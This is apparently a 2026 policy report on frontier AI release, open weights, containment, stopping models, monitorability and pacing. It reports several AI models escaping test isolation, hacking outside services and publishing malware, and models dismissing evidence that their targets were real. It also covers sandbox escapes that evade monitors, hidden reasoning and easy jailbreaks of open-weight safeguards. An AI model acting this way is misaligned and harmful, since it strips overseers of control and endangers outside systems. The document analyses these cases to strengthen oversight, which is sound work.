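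### Withdrawal of Fable 5 and the delay of GPT-5.6

In June the US government twice intervened in who could use a frontier model. On 12 June, days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. The order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to identify those users, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic redeploys Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US lifts export curbs*. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that customers got Fable 5 back on 1 July.

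The suspension is good evidence that a company can reverse the release of an online service. Anthropic shut off access for everyone at once, which would have been impossible if people had downloaded the weights. But the Glasswing partners lost Mythos 5 along with everyone else, so defenders lost the head start they were meant to have. Unusually, the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lifland notes that it may therefore have delayed some internal use but did not delay development.

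Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*, reports that before GPT-5.6 launched, officials asked OpenAI to release it first to a short list of trusted partners, with the government approving customers one by one. The request came out of talks with the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science policy. OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview on 26 June, but objected to making such a process the default because it kept the best tools from ordinary users and cyber defenders.

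The Commerce Department approved the public launch after a government testing centre ran additional tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launches Thursday*. OpenAI released the model to everyone on 9 July, thirteen days after the preview began. At today's pace, task length grows by about 9% in that time, so the delay barely widened the gap between what OpenAI had and what the public could use. In FAST BUT EVEN, task length would have grown by about 35%.

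Lifland's objection therefore applies much more to the handling of Mythos than to that of GPT-5.6. A short delay with a clear end can allow time for extra tests without leaving the public far behind. Approving customers one at a time would be a poor way to run a longer delay, because officials would decide which defenders get help and could easily become the bottleneck.

### Immediate, staged and withheld release in the three cases

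In the numerical cases, immediate release gives everyone each model as soon as the company finishes it. Under staged release, trusted defenders get each model immediately and the public gets it two months later, about as long as the first Glasswing partners had Mythos Preview before Fable 5 came out. Under withheld release, the company keeps everything after the 1-hour model to itself, then gives everyone the 16-hour model two months after finishing it.

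| | STEADY | JUMP | FAST BUT EVEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest step the public meets: immediate or staged release | 2 times | 8 times | 2 times |
| Largest step the public meets: withheld release | 16 times | 16 times | 16 times |
| Internal-public gap when the company finishes the 16-hour model: staged release | 2 times | 8 times | 4 times |
| Internal-public gap at the same moment: withheld release | 16 times | 16 times | 16 times |

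Withholding models harms preparedness most when progress is smooth. In STEADY, it replaces four doublings spread over sixteen months with a single sixteenfold step. In JUMP, the public would face an eightfold step anyway, so withholding only doubles the size of that step. If a company withholds models because it fears a jump, but progress turns out to be smooth, its policy will create a jump for the public.

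Immediate release keeps the steps between public models as small as the technology allows, but in JUMP it gives attackers a 16-hour model on the same day as defenders, when nobody outside the company has used a model above 2 hours. Staged release gives defenders a two-month head start in every case. They need the head start least in STEADY, because the whole public will already have used the 8-hour model. In FAST BUT EVEN, two months may be too short to make the fixes but long enough for the company's own models to quadruple in task length.

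Two months would not have been enough for most open-source maintainers in 2026 to fix the serious flaws reported to them. By 22 May, six weeks after Glasswing began, they had fixed 75 of the 530 that Anthropic had reported. A large company that repairs its own code could do most of the work in two months.

Staged release does not by itself shrink the step in JUMP, but a company can add some intermediate steps. At month 8 it could give the public a deliberately weakened version that manages 4-hour tasks, then an 8-hour version at month 9 and the full model at month 10. The length of tasks that public models can manage would then double three times, a month apart, much as in FAST BUT EVEN. OpenAI has suggested related options for risky models, such as limiting them to constrained environments or releasing tools that the AI has made instead of the AI itself. The weakened version might not fail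 in the same ways as the full one, and users might find a way around its limits, so a month without trouble would be only modest evidence that the next step was safe.

### The release policy that assumes least

Immediate release is acceptable only if the new model is fairly harmless or the safeguards work on the first day. A developer that withholds the model assumes that internal use is safe, that nobody will steal the weights, that no competitor will release a similar model first, and that society can absorb the model all at once when it is released.

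For a short staged release, the company only has to be able to choose its early users sensibly and switch off access if something goes wrong, and the early users have to be able to do something useful with the time. The company doesn't have to know whether the model is on trend. The suspension of Fable 5 shows that a company can switch off an online service, and Glasswing shows that some early users can make good use of a head start.

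A staged release needs a default end date. Without one, it can turn into indefinite withholding, because the company can always find another test to run and has less and less commercial reason to finish. The company should widen access on the announced date unless it publishes a specific reason to wait, such as a failed test or a safeguard that isn't ready. Outsiders could then judge the reason, and would at least know that a stronger model existed. In some areas, including much of biology, defenders gain little from the abilities that attackers want. The company should keep blocking requests for those abilities after the date instead of delaying the whole model.

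Lifland's argument also implies that a company should treat use by its own researchers as a stage of the release, since this may be the model's most consequential use. Lifland would have companies publicly release models that can do nearly all AI research before using them for that research. He acknowledges that internal use may help a company judge whether its model is trustworthy, but would prefer that use to start with lower-stakes work. A company that isn't ready to go that far could still ensure that when a model helps build its successor, the safeguards are at least as strong as those outside customers would face.

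## Downloadable model weights and the time society has to prepare

A staged release is fairly safe because the company can switch off access if something goes wrong. It can do this with a *closed* model, which people can use only through a service that the developer controls. It loses that option when it releases an *open-weight model*, whose weights anyone can download, run and alter.

The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, improve its filters and withdraw the model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in its July 2026 analysis, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, that publishing the weights removes these options permanently, because copies run on private computers that nobody monitors. Training a model to refuse harmful requests still has some effect, but anyone with the weights can often undo it easily.

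A model's capabilities can also jump to a more dangerous level after people have downloaded its weights, when it is too late for a release test to matter. The Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and announced the much stronger GLM-5.3 two months later. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Z.ai built the new model on the old one's base and got the whole improvement from *post-training*, the training that follows pretraining. Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026) says Z.ai reported a rise from 24.4 to 54.4 on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for real software flaws. Anyone with the GLM-5.2 weights, enough computing power and similar methods could have attempted the same improvement.

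### The arguments for and against publishing weights

Researchers outside the big companies need weights for some kinds of safety research, including some of AISI's own. An organisation that runs its own copy can keep its data private and adapt the model to its work, and no supplier can change or discontinue it. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in June, all its customers lost access at once, which could not have happened to users of a downloaded model. Open-weight models are also much cheaper. AISI calculated that hacking tasks that both models always solved cost $6.12 per task with GLM-5.2 and $15.17 with Claude Opus 4.6.

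Wide access can help defenders too. Baptista and Chen report Z.ai's argument that advanced tools should be available to small security teams and open-source developers, not controlled by a few closed-model companies. The best example so far is Hugging Face's investigation of the break-in by OpenAI's models. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 because the safeguards on US frontier models blocked its requests. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems built to stop one attack can stop millions more.

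The argument against publishing weights is that criminals get the same model without the safeguards. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Anthropic's researchers used simple tricks to get around GLM-5.3's protections, the tricks worked between 64% and 100% of the time. They never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic has an interest in this result because it competes with Z.ai, but AISI had also found that safeguards barely interfered with its tests of earlier open-weight models.

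Defenders may also be too slow to benefit from the same tools as attackers. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI calls Delangue's argument overstated, saying that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

Trusted access to a closed model can meet part of Hugging Face's need, but it doesn't help defenders whom the company offering it turns away or doesn't know about. For everyone else, the harm from publishing a model's weights depends heavily on timing. Even a model with no new abilities may add a lot of danger if defenders haven't yet prepared for what it can do, but it adds little if they have.

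### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term *adaptation buffer* for the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. During this time, people know what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare, for instance by helping power companies rework their security or by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

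Toner expects every buffer to end. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, but the cost of reproducing any particular level of ability falls quickly. Controls on huge data centres may limit who can build the strongest model, but they cannot stop the spread of a fixed ability, such as helping a beginner attack a power grid, once a small group of chips is enough to reproduce it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched the best models from a year or less before.

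The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that controls on nuclear weapons cost an enormous amount and were enforceable partly because bombs need enriched uranium. AI has no equivalent once the weights are public. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) adds that limiting the spread of AI becomes harder as more developers appear, and that these limits block good uses as well as bad ones.

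People can lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread of a capability or by forecasting it sooner. Toner supports both, but forecasts of particular abilities have a poor record. If a capability arrives in a jump, there may be no useful forecast of it, but delaying its spread still helps.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Most estimates of the lag measure the months between an open-weight model and the earliest closed model that did equally well. To compare models, AISI used 70 short hacking tasks and several simulated networks, including The Last Ones. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used an index of hacking ability, and Epoch AI used its index of general ability. The blog post *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests, eight of which were private.

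| Estimate | Ability measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General, average since January | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General, public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General, private tests | 8–10 months |

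The last two rows suggest that public tests make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are, perhaps because developers can tune their models to tests they can see. But AISI did not try hard to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it may have slightly overestimated the gap. It had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 and concluded that the gap had narrowed. Barry's later figure makes that trend less certain, though Barry and AISI used different tests.

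A lag in months does not show how much stronger the closed models are. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another general index, matching a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. With a six-month lag, the best closed model can do tasks 2.8 times as long as the best open-weight model can in STEADY, and 64 times as long in FAST BUT EVEN if doubling continues.

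Past lags are also not a reliable way to predict how quickly others will match the next jump. AISI warned in July that it could not tell from its result whether open-weight models would match the recent leaps by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Z.ai published the GLM-5.3 weights on 28 August, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 too could build complete attacks on its own. Closed models have since moved ahead again. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored above the earlier trend on Epoch's general index. Most of the estimates in the table are older than that model.

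### Six months of warning, if anyone knows

Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can do 16-hour tasks, and open-weight developers reach each level of capability six months after the leading closed company. Defenders start preparing when they learn of a model that can do tasks of 4 hours or more. The last two columns show how long they have before anyone can download a model that can do 16-hour tasks.

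| Case | Closed company has a model at 4 hours or more | Closed company has a 16-hour model | 16-hour weights available | Warning if the company announces each model at once | Warning if it keeps each model secret for six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEADY | month 8 | month 16 | month 22 | 14 months | 8 months |
| JUMP | month 8 | month 8 | month 14 | 6 months | none |
| FAST BUT EVEN | month 2 | month 4 | month 10 | 8 months | 2 months |

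In STEADY, defenders get eight months of warning from the trend and six more from the lag. In JUMP, only the lag can give them warning. If the danger is kept secret throughout the lag, they would first learn of it when the weights were already available.

The calculation assumes that open-weight developers make progress on their own. If they learn mostly by imitating public models, secrecy slows them too, and the six months begin only when the closed company releases its model. A company unsure which is true can announce what its model can do without giving anyone access. The announcement may encourage competitors to look for the same advance, but it also lets defenders start work.

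Anthropic began using Mythos internally six weeks before announcing it, and those weeks were about a quarter of the time between first internal use and the release of GLM-5.3's weights. The remaining time helped the Glasswing partners but was too short for most open-source maintainers, who still had not fixed most of the flaws reported to them two months after the weights came out.

### Delays, retraining tests and filtered data

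A developer could promise to publish weights only after a closed model of similar ability has been in use for a set time, such as six months. This policy depends much less on a forecast, because the waiting period starts when an ability appears, even if it was unexpected. If an open-weight developer is the first to make a jump, no comparable closed model exists, so the weights stay private. Toner sees value in the existing habit of publishing open equivalents months or years after closed models.

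The promise would have to specify what counts as use, including whether limited access does. GLM-5.3 scored slightly above GPT-5.6 Sol on the test of finding known flaws. When Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, GPT-5.6 Sol had been publicly available for seven weeks, and selected defenders had used Mythos Preview for nearly five months. A six-month rule would have delayed GLM-5.3 whether or not limited access counted, while a three-month rule would have delayed it only if limited access did not count.

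Z.ai held the weights back for two weeks while it gave security partners early access and ran extra safety checks, but the safeguards were still easy to defeat afterwards. The licence adds little protection. 凤凰网's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a Chinese news report, states that only organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion need a security review, and only if they offer the model to others as a service. Delay also depends on every capable developer taking part, since one early release ends the extra time to prepare for everyone. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models did not appear to cover open models in August.

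Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can also retrain the model to be as dangerous as possible and test the result. In 2025, OpenAI retrained its open-weight model gpt-oss for biology and hacking, and found that the retrained version was still weaker than its closed model o3, which was below the company's High threshold. OpenAI used this result in deciding to publish. A retraining test is much more informative than a test of refusals because it measures what an attacker could do after removing the safeguards.

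The developer can run this test only with the training methods it has at the time, and later methods can add a lot to what a model can do. With GLM-5.3, two months of further work more than doubled a score on writing attacks. A developer therefore needs a large safety margin even after this kind of test, because it can't withdraw the copies if a later test finds the model dangerous. If the retrained model comes close to a dangerous level, the developer should not publish it.

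The third precaution is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. In the 2025 paper *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text about dangerous biology out of the data they used to train small models. The models did not regain the missing knowledge even after further training on 300 million tokens of such text, and the filtering did not harm their other abilities. But they could still use the information if someone supplied it in a prompt, so an attacker might get around the filter by giving the model a search engine.

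Developers can filter dangerous knowledge out of training data without predicting when a jump in capabilities will come, though they must decide which knowledge is dangerous. Filtering may work less well on a much stronger model, which might be able to work out what was removed. It is also poorly suited to preventing hacking, because a model that understands software well enough to repair it has most of the knowledge needed to attack it. Dangerous knowledge in biology is more specialised, so filtering it out looks well worth doing before any model's weights become public.

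### Preparing society instead of restricting models

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that work despite this. They call resilience the most neglected of these defences and say it must become central. They also expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think people and organisations will change more slowly and so limit how fast AI affects society. On this view, a sudden improvement in models need not cause an equally sudden change in society.

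History gives this argument some support. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes how the use of AI lags decades behind its invention in fields where safety matters, such as medicine. But a hospital that takes years to adopt an AI tool may take just as long to replace insecure software, while an attacker can act without anyone's approval. These bottlenecks could therefore delay AI's benefits and society's protection more than they delay its misuse.

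*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) examines one such delay, the *patch gap* between the publication of a security fix and its arrival on users' computers. The researchers gave GLM-5.3 fixes that Mozilla had published for Firefox but had not yet sent to users. The model used the fixes to find the flaws and built working attacks on six recent versions, for about $1,000 each. A victim only had to load a web page for the attacker to read files and steal passwords. Finding more flaws can temporarily make this problem worse, because each published fix shows attackers where to look.

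Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that US critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can safeguard it. Woollaston (2026) reports in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to societal resilience. But a power company that needs two years to replace its control systems cannot do it in the six months available under JUMP, whatever its budget. Toner concedes, "I don't particularly like our chances", if AI advances very fast and brings several new threats at once.

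This objection is strong against a plan to start building resilience only when a dangerous model appears, but much weaker against starting now. Offline backups, practice at running a water plant by hand, stocks of protective equipment, and vaccines that work against many viruses are useful whichever model comes next, and they also help against attacks and epidemics that don't involve AI. Software projects can also shrink the patch gap by sending out updates as soon as they publish the fixes.

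## Containing models and being able to stop them

Hospitals and power companies may need years to prepare for stronger AI. An AI company can act much sooner to limit what its own model can reach, as long as the weights are still on computers it controls. Containment covers these limits and protecting the weights from theft.

*Alignment* concerns what a model tries to do. An aligned model leaves other people's systems alone even if it has a way in. Containment withholds the connection a model would need to break in, whether or not it would try. Containment is also separate from release policy, because a company that never plans to release a model still has to decide whether the model can use the internet during training.

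Containment has several layers, and a large jump in capability could weaken each of them.

| Layer | What it does | How a much stronger model could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Cuts training and test computers off from the internet and from each other | The model may find a connection nobody knew about |
| Limited permissions | Gives the model only the files, tools and passwords it needs | The model may do more harm with the same permissions |
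| Monitoring | Detects dangerous behaviour | The model may leave less evidence |
| Weight protection | Keeps thieves, staff and the model itself from copying the weights | More capable thieves may want the weights |
| Halting | Stops the model's output | The model may do the harm before anyone reacts |
| Withdrawal | Ends staff or public access | People may already depend on the model |

### Why containment needs no forecast

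A model on a training computer with no internet connection cannot attack a hospital, even if it has just learned to hack, so the company doesn't have to know when that ability will appear. In JUMP, the isolation that contained the 2-hour model is already in place when the 16-hour model arrives.

A company has to isolate a model before it has the finished model's test results. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development. Waiting for those results may leave the isolation too late.

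Containment also has to be strong enough for the model that emerges, which may not be the one the company expected. Suppose a company has three independent layers, and each stops 90% of a 2-hour model's attempts to escape. The model then escapes in 0.1% of attempts. If a 16-hour model gets past each layer half the time, it escapes in 12.5% of attempts, or 125 times as often. Even at a rate of 0.1%, there is a 63% chance of at least one escape over 1,000 attempts. Real layers may also fail together because they share a weakness, such as a service they all rely on.

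In JUMP, the company would have to test barriers meant for a 16-hour model using a model no stronger than a 2-hour one. It can partly make up for a weak tester by running many copies of it, giving it the design documents, or letting it start with one layer already broken. It can also remove connections instead of guarding them, since even a very capable model cannot use a connection that doesn't exist. But researchers still have to get data in and results out, so some connections always remain.

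### Escapes during tests in 2026

OpenAI had switched off some of its models' safeguards for the hacking test that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* states that nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

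According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release was mainly responsible. A rule that applied only before release would not have covered it. The report also says that AI agents that should have been isolated from each other communicated through a shared internal service.

Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environment connected. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

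It also blames the models, which tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real and pursued the exercise recklessly. One internal research model stopped when it realised its target was real. But when Anthropic reran the episode from earlier points, the model usually continued the attack, so its restraint may have been luck.

Meta disclosed that a model in development had hacked an outside system after an independent testing company misconfigured its internet access, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. In September, Google also confirmed that its models had entered real companies' systems during tests, as The Indian Express reported.

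In another case, reported in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking test, and the model took unauthorised actions against real targets without having to break through any barrier.

The Anthropic and Meta incidents did not require a jump in capability. A model that is exactly on trend can reach outside systems through a connection that someone left open by mistake. A simple check before each test would probably have helped. An ordinary program tries to reach an outside address, and the test does not start if the program succeeds. This takes seconds and works equally well for weak and strong models.

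Companies may also take a long time to notice an escape. One of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January, but the company found it only in August, having missed it in a July review of 141,006 test runs. A disconnected network contains a model whether or not anyone is watching, so the claim in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) that people cannot contain what they cannot see is slightly too strong. But someone still has to notice if the network turns out to be connected.

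Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August, before publishing its full assessment, Anthropic argued that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's. This may be true of its released products, since Anthropic calculates that the filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three main incidents. But the tests ran without those filters, and Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release checks had not indicated misalignment this severe.

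### OpenAI's autumn pause and new safeguards

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI began moving its research onto more isolated systems. On September 20, during the move, a configuration error gave a model in training limited internet access, and the model sent questions to an outside chatbot while working on a search task. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1 and added blocks in two independent layers.

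An eleven-day pause is short at today's pace, with task length growing by about 7% in that time, but in FAST BUT EVEN task length would grow by 29%. The model used the opening only to ask questions, which sounds harmless, but OpenAI could not assume that a stronger model would do the same.

Under the three-stage system OpenAI described in November, a safety review must assess both the model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage.

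| Stage | What the model can reach | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated environment with no live internet | Isolation and monitoring |
| Use by staff | The internet, internal messages, source code and company systems | Alignment, filters and monitoring |
| Public release | Customers and the tools and data they connect | Alignment, filters and investigation of misuse |

OpenAI says it relies on isolation during research because the models may not have finished their safety training, researchers may run far more copies at once than any customer would, and the models take huge numbers of actions that no person reviews. When OpenAI's models solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about 10,000 agents worked on it together.

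OpenAI separates its research systems from the internet with sandboxes, virtual machines (software that behaves like a separate computer) and network barriers. It also has its strongest models continually try to escape. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that these testers escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet, and communicated between tasks that should have been isolated. It is much better for a tester to find these holes than a model in training, but the results make it hard to believe that the testers have found them all. 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型突破网络限制，最强AI停训11天并升级安全防护* (2026), a Chinese news report, says OpenAI admitted that it cannot guarantee isolation against more capable models.

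The scheme is weakest when the model moves to staff use. OpenAI describes this as a large change in risk, because the model gets access to the internet and to the company's own code. After that, containment is no longer the main safeguard, and OpenAI has to rely on its alignment tests. In JUMP, those tests would have been designed for a 2-hour model, and the 16-hour model might recognise them. A sensible rule would be to give a surprisingly strong model much less access at first, even if it passes every test. For example, it could work on copies of the company's code before it touches the real systems.

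### How quickly a company can stop a model

OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central system that does this, and 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains how it works. Each research job needs permission every time it requests more output from the model. To stop a job, the monitoring system marks it as cancelled, and the model's servers reject its next request. If Control Room breaks or someone tampers with it, the servers reject every request it covers until it works again.

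This design seems good for abrupt progress, because it does not depend on each researcher having written a stop function, and a failure leaves the model off. But the 35 seconds start only when someone, or some program, gives the order:

time before the model stops = time to detect + time to decide + time to halt

On September 20, OpenAI's monitoring system detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at it three minutes later. The job stopped about two and a half hours after that. This seems slower than OpenAI's rules allowed. Since August, OpenAI had expected teams to pause an activity if they could not rule out a serious security violation within 30 minutes of the most urgent kind of alert, though the September alert may not have been of that kind.

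Jobs now stop automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. If 10,000 agents escaped at once, they could do 25,000 hours of work in two and a half hours. If monitoring detected them in 15 minutes and their jobs stopped 35 seconds later, they could do about 2,600 hours of work. OpenAI is trying to make the halt instant, but this would shorten the time from escape to halt by only about 4%, so faster detection would help far more.

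Halting a model doesn't undo what it has already done. A program it has started on someone else's computer can keep running, and nobody can take back data it has sent. US lawmakers have been promoting an "AI Kill Switch" bill, but a switch is useful only if someone knows when to press it and does so before the harm is complete.

### Models that are becoming harder to monitor

UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines *monitorability* as how well people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Companies often use one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions and the reasoning it writes as it works. OpenAI had earlier found this reasoning generally easy to monitor, but warned that it might not stay that way.

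In May, UK AISI reported that existing oversight methods still largely worked, but by December it was less confident. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than expected.

One of these properties is that models need to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports the institute's finding that GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about 6 minutes. A monitor that depends on written reasoning has nothing to read in such cases. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when asked, though they still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.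 The institute did not measure how often models do this without being asked.

The institute also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of all runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of the total.

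The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. This suggests that strong isolation also helps monitoring, because a longer and more complicated escape gives the monitor many more chances to detect it.

Letting the monitor read the model's reasoning does not always help. Anthropic tested some of its newer monitors on its own incidents, and one type would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. Anthropic's monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. A company should probably use one monitor that reads the reasoning and another that sees only the actions, and investigate if either raises an alarm.

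The rise from 6 minutes to 40 also shows that monitorability can change sharply between models. A company should therefore measure monitorability again before giving a new model more access, because a monitor that worked on the last model may not work on the next.

### Protecting the weights and withdrawing a model

None of these safeguards works on a stolen copy of the weights. METR compared company safety policies and found that eleven included measures to protect weights, while fewer included capability thresholds. As with isolation, the company has to set the level of protection before it knows how valuable the model will be. In JUMP, security that was adequate for a 2-hour model suddenly has to protect a model that many more criminals and governments would want.

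Limiting how much data can leave the building protects a model's weights in a way that depends very little on who the thief is. If the weights take up one terabyte and the company lets out only 10 gigabytes a day, a thief, or the model itself, would need 100 days to copy them out over the network. A limit like this works well for a research cluster that sends out little data, provided nobody can get around it. It is much harder to maintain once a model serves millions of customers, because the company has to keep the weights in many places and send out data all day.

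A company can still withdraw an online model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, or take it away from its own staff, as OpenAI did with its long-running model, but users then have to go back to an older model. In STEADY, customers who lose the 16-hour model can return to the 8-hour one, but in JUMP they return to a 2-hour model, which may be unable to do much of the work they have started giving to AI. The longer the new model has been in use, the more reluctant a company will be to withdraw it. The company should keep the old model running for a while and practise switching customers back, especially customers that can't stop work, such as hospitals.

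### What containment costs if progress is smooth

If every new model turns out to be on trend, the company uses strong containment each time without preventing a disaster, and this can delay research considerably. In August, a significant share of OpenAI's work on Astra was still waiting to move to more secure systems, and the company moved safety research first.

If containment made all research a tenth slower, the 16-hour model in STEADY would arrive at about month 18 instead of month 16. That delay is modest for a company whose competitors do the same, but a company acting alone would lose time to its competitors with every model.

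Isolating models also makes tests less realistic. The AI Security Institute had provided internet access because a real attacker would have it. If a model can do only half as much in an isolated test, the elicitation factor doubles. With tests every six months, this would raise the necessary safety margin from 4.8 times to about 9.5 times. Companies can build offline copies of websites and services, but these are never complete.

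Training in a simulated world might make models less careful in the real one. The Claude models that attacked real companies tended to explain away signs that their surroundings were real, and one decided that it was using a replica of the entire internet. A model that has only seen replicas would have more reason to believe it was in another one. Nobody has shown that offline training has this effect, but companies should test for it before they give a model live access.

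Outside scrutiny may suffer most. UK AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after its own incident and resumed most testing only around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). OpenAI rated Astra Critical during that pause. Anthropic now sets security requirements for outside testers who want to run unreleased models without safeguards. These requirements are reasonable after what happened, but small research groups may not be able to afford them. Companies could let these groups test inside the companies' own isolated systems and guarantee that they can publish their findings.

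## Slowing down: waiting periods, capability limits and pauses

Containment limits what a new model can do while the company studies it, but the company also needs enough time to study it before building a stronger one. In the autumn of 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both called for limits on AI progress, usually called *pacing*. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when companies in a given country, or internationally, develop AI above a specified level of capability. Four pacing tools are under discussion.

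| Tool | What it restricts | When the restriction ends |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | Using a new model to help build stronger ones | After a fixed time |
| Compute cap | The computing power a company may use for AI research | When whoever sets the cap raises it |
| Capability limit | Developing models above a set level | When companies can show that they have good enough safeguards |
| Pause | Training stronger models, or all AI research | After a fixed time, or when agreed conditions are met |

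### Amodei's two essays

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI progress. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI models help to build the next generation of models. He was also alarmed by the break-in at Hugging Face, and worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

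Amodei thinks calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about aligning later ones. He argues that today's models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. This argument works best if progress is smooth. In JUMP, researchers might learn very little about the 16-hour model from another year with the 2-hour one.

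The essay proposed a three-step plan. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a US law covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, so in JUMP the company would have to assess the 16-hour model even if it never released it. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as wanting states to be free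 to go further in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they complied with the law.

### Waiting periods

Amodei's speed limit is a waiting period during which a company could not use a significantly stronger new model to improve future ones. It would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen it substantially. Anthropic is trying a shorter version on its own. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research aimed at making future models more capable, according to the commitment quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

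Research does not stop during the wait, because the company carries on with its previous model. The wait therefore costs less time than its own length:

time lost = length of wait × (1 − research speed with the old model / research speed with the new one)

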